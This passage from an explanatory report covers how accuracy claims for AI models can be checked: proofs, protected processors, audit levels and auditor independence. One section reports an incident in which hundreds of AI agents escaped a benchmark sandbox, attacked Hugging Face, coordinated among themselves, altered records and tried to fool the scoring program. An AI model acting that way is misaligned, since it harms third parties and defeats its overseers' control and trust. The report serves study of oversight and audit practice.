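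The proven score still applies to the rounded version. If the developer supplies the original, the hospital can compare the two on the same scans, as it would for any other change of version, or insist on receiving the rounded one.

Song objects that a provider honestly serving the original model could not prove some of its real answers, because the rounded version would have answered differently. Song proposes checking randomly chosen pieces of the original computation instead, allowing for normal rounding errors. At the default settings, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would require 2,073 samples per response instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work to produce each proof. In a mode that takes fewer samples, Song's prototype needed 450 seconds of processor time for a model with 0.6 billion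 parameters.

### Tests inside a protected processor

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner can't read or change. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret signing key. When a program starts, the processor measures it by calculating a hash of the loaded code. The processor can then sign a statement containing this hash and the program's result, a process called remote attestation.

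Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a test around this. For the hospital, it would work like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a test program and publish its hash.
2. The processor loads the program, which creates an encryption key inside the sealed area. The processor signs the key together with the program's hash.
3. Both sides check the signature and the hash. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted scans and labels.
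4. The program runs the model on the scans and releases only the score.
5. The processor signs a record of the score with hashes of the weights, the test data and the program, and the auditor publishes it.

The developer never sees the scans, so the auditor can reuse them to test the next version. No one has to convert the program into constraints, and a reader can check the signature almost instantly.

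Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) used the same idea in *Laminator* to sign individual entries on a model card, including accuracy. They tested six small models, the largest with 14.7 million parameters. Hashing the files and signing the accuracy figure added at most 0.35% to the running time of a test already inside the enclave, which leaves out any slowdown from the enclave itself. The developer supplies the test data, and the processor would sign a 90% accuracy whether it came from 1,000 easy scans or 1,000 typical ones. A reader can't tell which were used unless a trusted organisation has vouched for the test set with that hash.

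Schnabl and colleagues measured the full cost for a language model with 8 billion parameters, which they compressed to fit into the enclave. They compared it with the same compressed model on an ordinary processor with the same number of cores, and with the uncompressed model on a graphics processor:

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
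| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on 500 MMLU questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor, mainly because it required a larger rented machine. By the prices in the paper's table, it cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure is for the ordinary processor. Most of the extra cost came from doing without a graphics processor. Some newer graphics processors can run protected programs, and Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead with these to be as low as a factor of five.

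The 1.2-point difference between the enclave and the ordinary processor is well within chance for 500 questions. The larger gap to the graphics processor probably comes mostly from compression. An enclave can sign a statement that one set of weights is a compressed version of another, but that doesn't make 51.4% the accuracy of the original.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, April 2026) applies attestation to individual decisions. In its design, a public agency uses a language model to help score grant proposals and keeps the model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. The agency publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model and rules in advance. For each proposal, the processor signs a record containing hashes of the submitted file and of the text the model read, measurements of the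 model and rules, the scores and the time.

If an applicant appeals, an independent body can use the record to check that the approved model read the right proposal and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. The body would also have to repeat the step that strips hidden text from the file, because that step runs outside the enclave. Bicakci stresses that such a record doesn't show that the evaluation was fair or scientifically correct. He reports no measurements of the overhead.

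### Trust in the hardware

With a protected processor, the hospital has to trust the chip maker to have designed the sealed area properly, to keep its signing keys secret and to certify only genuine chips. It also relies on physical security, since whoever houses the machine might tamper with it. Researchers have broken such protections. Someone who extracts a signing key could sign any score, and the signature would look genuine.

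Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on processors from several manufacturers, so that each reader can rely on the one they trust most. This makes a score harder to fake, but it also puts the weights at greater risk, because a single compromised processor is enough to leak them.

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on a chip maker, but the hospital still has to trust the mathematical assumptions behind it and the software that checks it. A mistake in the constraints could let a false result through. According to Solberg, Anthropic's researchers proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in the proof-checking language Lean, but only tested the programs that carry it out.

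### What commercial providers offer

Customers can't yet get this kind of evidence from the large AI services. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a feasibility survey published in September, examined documentation from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, most of it from May 2026. Amazon, Google and OpenAI had tools that tested a model and reported the results to the customer, but none signed its reports cryptographically. OpenAI's tool was due to shut down at the end of November.

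An ordinary signature shows who issued a report and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer could have signed a false figure. To support the figure itself, the signature has to come from a processor that ran the test, or the report has to include a proof.

Ansari estimates that signed evidence from protected hardware could reach customers within two or three years, since Google and others already rent out suitable machines. The survey puts proofs for leading models five to ten years away because they are far too expensive to be commercially viable. Solberg's results two months later suggest this estimate is too pessimistic for occasional tests, at least for open models. A factor of 41 to 50 is still too much for most everyday answers.

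### Proof for customers' queries

A proven test score doesn't show which model answers the hospital's queries the next day. To show that, the developer has to supply a proof or a signature for those answers too, tied to the same commitment. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that full proofs suit audits on demand, while sampling or protected hardware works better for a steady stream of queries.

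South and colleagues suggest that the service answer immediately and prove an answer later only if a customer challenges it. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 10% of a hospital's scans, and the hospital challenges 30 randomly chosen answers. If each answer includes a disease score to several decimal places, the cheaper model's score will almost always differ from the committed model's, and the chance of catching the provider is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If the answers are only "diseased" or "healthy" and the two models disagree on one scan in ten, the provider can prove most of the substituted answers because the committed model gives the same ones, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%.

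Such a challenge is more conclusive than a statistical test for substitution, because it needs only one answer that the provider can't prove. The provider should sign each answer when giving it, so that it can't deny the answer later. A successful proof shows that the committed model gives the same answer, but not that this model actually ran. This doesn't affect accuracy, since the hospital got the answer that the tested model would have given.

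On protected hardware, the processor can sign every answer. Duddu and colleagues found that this added between 40% and nearly 4,000% to the time their small models took to give a single answer, because signing often took longer than running the model. It was quicker for the processor to certify a signing key once and let the program sign each answer with that key. Their reported times show that this reduced the overhead to between 17% and 117%, although their table lists these ratios as 0.17% and 1.17%. A large model takes much longer to run, so signing would add a smaller percentage to the total time.

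The table sets out how far each kind of evidence supports the claims behind a test score:

| Claim | Zero-knowledge proof | Protected processor |
|---|---|---|
| The committed weights produced these outputs | Proved, if the cryptography and the checking software are sound | Shown, if the chip maker, its keys and the physical security are sound |
| The developer did not fit the model to the test | Only if it committed before it could see the cases | Only if it had not seen the cases elsewhere |
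| Somebody counted the score correctly | The auditor counts, or the developer supplies a further proof | The signed program counts |
| The labels are right | No | No |
| The test cases resemble real use | No | No |
| The same model serves customers | Only for answers that come with their own proof | Only for answers that come with their own signature |

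## Independent auditors, their access and their incentives

A developer can't always publish the evidence behind an accuracy figure. Its test scans may be confidential medical records, and it may treat its training data and internal test logs as trade secrets. An auditor can examine this material in private and publish only a conclusion. The hospital still has to take that conclusion on trust, but it comes from someone who has seen the evidence and, ideally, gains nothing from a favourable result.

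An auditor can also check what cryptographic evidence leaves open, such as the accuracy of the labels and the choice of test cases. With access to the scans, an auditor can have other radiologists relabel a sample and can compare the test patients with patients at the hospitals that use the model. The auditor can also ask the developer's staff how many other versions they tested.

A clean audit is stronger evidence of accuracy when the auditor is less likely to pass an inaccurate model. The independent test that raised the hospital's confidence from 50% to 95% would pass an inaccurate model only 5% of the time. If an auditor hopes for the developer's business next year and would pass an inaccurate model 40% of the time, a pass raises the hospital's confidence from 50% to only 70%. A strict auditor and a lenient one might write identical reports, so the hospital needs to know what the auditor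 could see, who chose the auditor and who paid.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much readers must still take on trust after an audit. They designed the levels for safety and security claims by companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, but the levels can also be applied to accuracy claims. Several contributors work for organisations that carry out or promote such audits, so they have an interest in demand for them.

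| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor checks directly | What the reader must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system for a few weeks, through queries to several versions, a few internal documents and some interviews | How the system performs on the auditor's own tests | The company's statements about its practices |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's practices for months, including output probabilities, samples of logs, decision records and interviews across departments | Whether the company ran its internal tests as described, and whether the tested system is the one in use | The parts that the auditor didn't sample are similar, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
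| AAL-3, high | All the company's activities over several years, including weights, records of computing use and continuous monitoring | Whether the company has left out a major training run, and whether earlier findings still hold | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus inspections of hardware, unannounced visits and several separate audit teams | Whether the company is deliberately deceiving the auditors | The hardware supply chain and cryptographic tools have no unknown flaws |

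An AAL-1 auditor of the hospital's model could run a fresh set of labelled scans through the developer's service. An AAL-2 auditor could also repeat some of the tests behind the 90% figure on the card, look for unfavourable results the developer left out, and confirm that hospitals receive the version the developer tested.

Brundage and colleagues expect the two lower levels to detect mistakes much better than fraud. Suppose the developer keeps records of 200 test runs, ten of which contain wrong results. An auditor who repeats 30 randomly chosen runs has an 81% chance of including at least one of the ten. This works if the errors are honest, because the developer doesn't know which records to hide. A developer that does know can leave the ten off the list it gives the auditor, who could then repeat all 190 remaining runs without finding anything wrong.

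The auditor needs evidence from outside the list to catch the omission. At AAL-3, this could come from compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company used with the work it disclosed. If the company used enough computing power for 200 runs but listed only 190, the auditor can ask about the other ten. A whistleblower could also reveal the unlisted runs.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that neither of the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, was yet technically and organisationally feasible. One reason is that auditors would need confidence that nothing important is missing, and some important actions, such as an employee carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, leave very little trace. Auditors would also need to see sensitive information that companies have good reason to protect, and to continuously monitor systems that can change within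 moments. The cryptographic tools that might ease these problems were still too inefficient for use at scale. They suggested that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when hundreds of them broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model repository. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what the agents had done. Their examination was unusually well documented.

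Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published their findings on 26 August together with the terms:

| Term | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Investigators | Two from METR and one from Redwood Research |
| Time at OpenAI | Six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August |
| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance |
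| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the records dated from 7 July or later |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged |
| Payment | None, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | The investigators could describe the scope and main terms; OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |

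The six questions were which models took part, what instructions they had received, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for a seventh question, about whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Press accounts had generally described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the benchmark.

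The investigation's scope excluded confirming OpenAI's own account, the effectiveness of its safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and whether the company's planned remedies would work. OpenAI published a separate report on the same day as the investigators, who had not seen it beforehand. Their work therefore does not verify OpenAI's report, even on points where the two agree. OpenAI also drew partly on the investigators' findings when it wrote its report, which makes any agreement between the two weaker evidence.

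OpenAI supplied all the records. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided a much larger one. Greenblatt later wrote that their understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" once they had the larger set.

The investigators tested the larger set for gaps by drawing 100 messages at random from the message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. This is a good check because an agent whose transcript is missing may still have left messages. But it relies on the message records being complete, and those also came from OpenAI. The investigators concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. The agents had altered some of the records, and the investigators could not rule out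 alterations they had missed.

Three investigators could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than human researchers'. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the incident. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators warned this dependence could weaken their work. They could not run new experiments on the model behind most of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated it. The company said its own researchers had no access to it either.

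### The dispute over the terms

Critics objected mainly to OpenAI's control over the investigation. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit the company with inviting respected outsiders, but point out that a company with a strong interest in the outcome decided who would investigate and what they would see. They also criticise the period covered, because related activity had begun in May and continued after 13 July.

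Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal agency to investigate serious AI incidents, with the power to demand documents and testimony. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes whether or not the airline agrees. Such an agency could also hire outside experts like METR.

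The investigators defended the arrangement as an excellent precedent. OpenAI had shared raw records of its models' reasoning, invited the team back twice to fill gaps, and let it question nine researchers during a busy period. Their report was also more informative than OpenAI's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report ran to 37 pages, against 91 for the outside report, and omitted the specific prompt the company had given the agents. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what he already knew, but the outside report astonished him.

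The investigators and their critics agree on some points. Cotra, one of the investigators, said the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer for such scrutiny. Critics who want a government investigator can accept that, without one, a limited outside investigation was better than none.

OpenAI's right to redact probably weakened the report less than its narrow scope did. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The report also contains findings that embarrassed OpenAI, and neither the company nor investigators who hoped to work with it again had much reason to invent them. But the lack of criticism of OpenAI's safeguards isn't evidence that they work, because the investigators had agreed not to assess them.

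The investigators also disclosed that some of their decisions about drafting and redaction were affected by concern that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, although they stood by their substantive conclusions. METR had previously worked under tighter terms when it reviewed OpenAI's tests on an open-weight model. METR (2025) disclosed that a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post about that review to the company for approval. METR has a policy of refusing payment, which removes one reason to please a developer, but it still needs the developer's permission to do the work.

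### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Most tests that leading developers cite in their documentation don't involve an outsider. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

An auditor may favour a paying client even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the client decides whom to hire next time. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that audit firms avoid depending heavily on any one client and keep audits separate from consulting. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but that limit may be hard to meet in AI, which has few leading developers. Brundage and colleagues also recommend waiting periods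 for people who move between developers and auditors, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit.

The best evidence on such reforms comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Gujarat already required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported the results to the regulator. The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones:

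| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central fund paid a fixed fee |
| Checks on the auditor | Little or no checking | Technicians repeated a random 20% of the measurements |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Extra pay for accurate reports in the second year |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the difference did not come only from assigning better auditors.

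A clean report from a dependent auditor can be weak evidence of compliance. Under the old rules, 41% of plants complied with the particle limit and 93% received a clean report. Even if every compliant plant received one, a clean report raised the probability of compliance only from 41% to 44% (41 / 93). If the new rules cut false clean reports for particles by 80%, as they did for all readings, that probability would rise to about 80%.

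Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The plants presumably expected the regulator to act on honest reports, since it could impose costly penalties, including closure.

Each reform addresses a different weakness. With random assignment, an auditor can't win a client by being lenient. Central payment stops the plant from withholding or negotiating the fee. Repeat measurements, known as back-checks, raise the chance of catching a false reading, which makes a penalty an effective deterrent. But every plant in the new group received the whole package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed.

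### From smokestacks to models

The conflict of interest in Gujarat closely resembles the one in AI, where developers generally choose their auditors and set the terms. As with a pollution reading, someone else can repeat an accuracy test and compare the results. A regulator could assign an auditor to test the hospital's model on 1,000 secret scans, then have a different auditor repeat a fifth of such tests on new scans from the same population. If the model is 90% accurate and both tests are sound, the two results should usually differ by less than 3 percentage points. If the first auditor repeatedly reported much higher accuracy than the second, that would suggest the first was careless or biased.

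Other AI audits are harder to repeat. Two competent, honest teams could spend months examining a company's safety practices and reach different conclusions. A back-check would need to examine the auditor's evidence and reasoning instead of a single number. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body for this, modelled on the board that inspects the auditors of US public companies. The body could have another auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and could withdraw the first auditor's accreditation.

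Random assignment works best when there are many interchangeable auditors. In early 2026 the specialised auditing organisations probably had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, at 15 to 20. With so few auditors, random assignment could easily select a team that lacked the right skills or had recently worked for the developer.

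In the Gujarat trial, plants could not refuse an audit, and the regulator backed the auditors. Where AI audits are voluntary, paying auditors from a central fund would end their financial tie to the developer, but they would still need its permission. That need troubled the METR investigators even though they took no fee. The trial therefore supports combining compulsory access, outside payment and repeat tests more strongly than it supports central payment alone.

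Brundage and colleagues list several other possible sources of money, including insurers, businesses that use AI in high-risk work, and a levy on the industry. They consider insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But they don't recommend a particular system, since few studies have tested the alternatives.

### Company responses to outside findings

An audit protects the public only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the broadest study of how often that happens. It examined 449 reports on advanced AI models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings.

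The researchers classified 211 of the findings as potential safety hazards under the developers' published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%). A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the company explicitly linked to the finding.

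The study uses only public evidence. A company may have fixed a flaw without announcing it, or announced a fix without mentioning the evaluator who found the problem. Publicising some fixes could also help attackers. The 86% figure therefore shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company ignored a finding or quietly dealt with it. It is not an estimate of how often companies ignored findings.

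Governments rarely acted on the findings. The researchers identified some policy use for 40 of the 211 hazards, but binding action in only one case. They compare this with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for companies to respond and for someone to verify the repair. For the hospital's model, such procedures could require an auditor who measures 80% accuracy to notify every customer, and bar the developer from advertising 90% again until a new test supports it.

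### Rules on publication and outside checking

Laws on advanced AI have so far relied more on publication than on audits. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new model. The report must describe how far outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require a developer to use any. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents to the state. Both laws penalise false statements, but neither requires an outside audit to check for them.

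According to Brundage and colleagues, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must undergo independent external evaluations, at least if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows the code complies with the EU's AI Act. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

Some newer US state laws require outside audits as well as published documentation. Six AI companies have also voluntarily pledged to hire independent auditors by 31 December 2026. These audits could be thorough or superficial, depending on the auditor's access and independence.

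These rules mainly concern severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models. A hospital can't assume that an audit under these rules covered the accuracy of a diagnostic product, even if the product is built on an audited model.

### Trade secrets and cost

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Weights are easy to copy and expensive to create, and an auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also covers the risk that outsiders with access could tamper with a model. It includes a matrix for matching each kind of access to its risks.

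Developers can let auditors see material that they keep from the public. Companies already show confidential records to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar precautions for AI, such as having auditors work at the developer's offices on monitored computers, dividing sensitive material among several people, and penalising leaks. The METR investigation worked roughly this way. The investigators read raw transcripts at OpenAI's offices, and the company allowed them to publish no more than thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property.

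Technical safeguards can restrict auditors' access further. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tested one such system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The system uses a protected processor to keep the model secret from the evaluator and the test secret from the developer. By January 2026 they had tried it only on small models not in commercial use.

If a developer still withholds evidence without justification, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion, as established auditing standards allow. This restores some of the pressure to disclose that Grossman and Milgrom described, because the refusal would count against the developer in a published report.

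Audits can also be expensive. Brundage and colleagues give these very uncertain estimates for leading AI companies:

| Level | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year |

The METR investigation suggests that analysis alone can be expensive. Its $400,000 of computing credits would have used up most or all of an AAL-1 budget before paying the investigators. These sums are small for a large developer. Even for a fairly small IBM model that cost about $10 million to develop, an AAL-1 audit could have cost just 3% to 6% of that. A start-up with one product might not be able to afford an audit, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some small companies might abandon a launch.

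An audit can cost much less when the claim is narrow. To check the 90% figure on the hospital's card, an auditor needs only the roughly 865 labelled scans of an ordinary accuracy test and the model's answers to them, not the model's weights or months of interviews. Buyers can also share the cost. If 100 hospitals use the same model and split a $300,000 audit, each pays $3,000, plus the cost of any test on its own patients.
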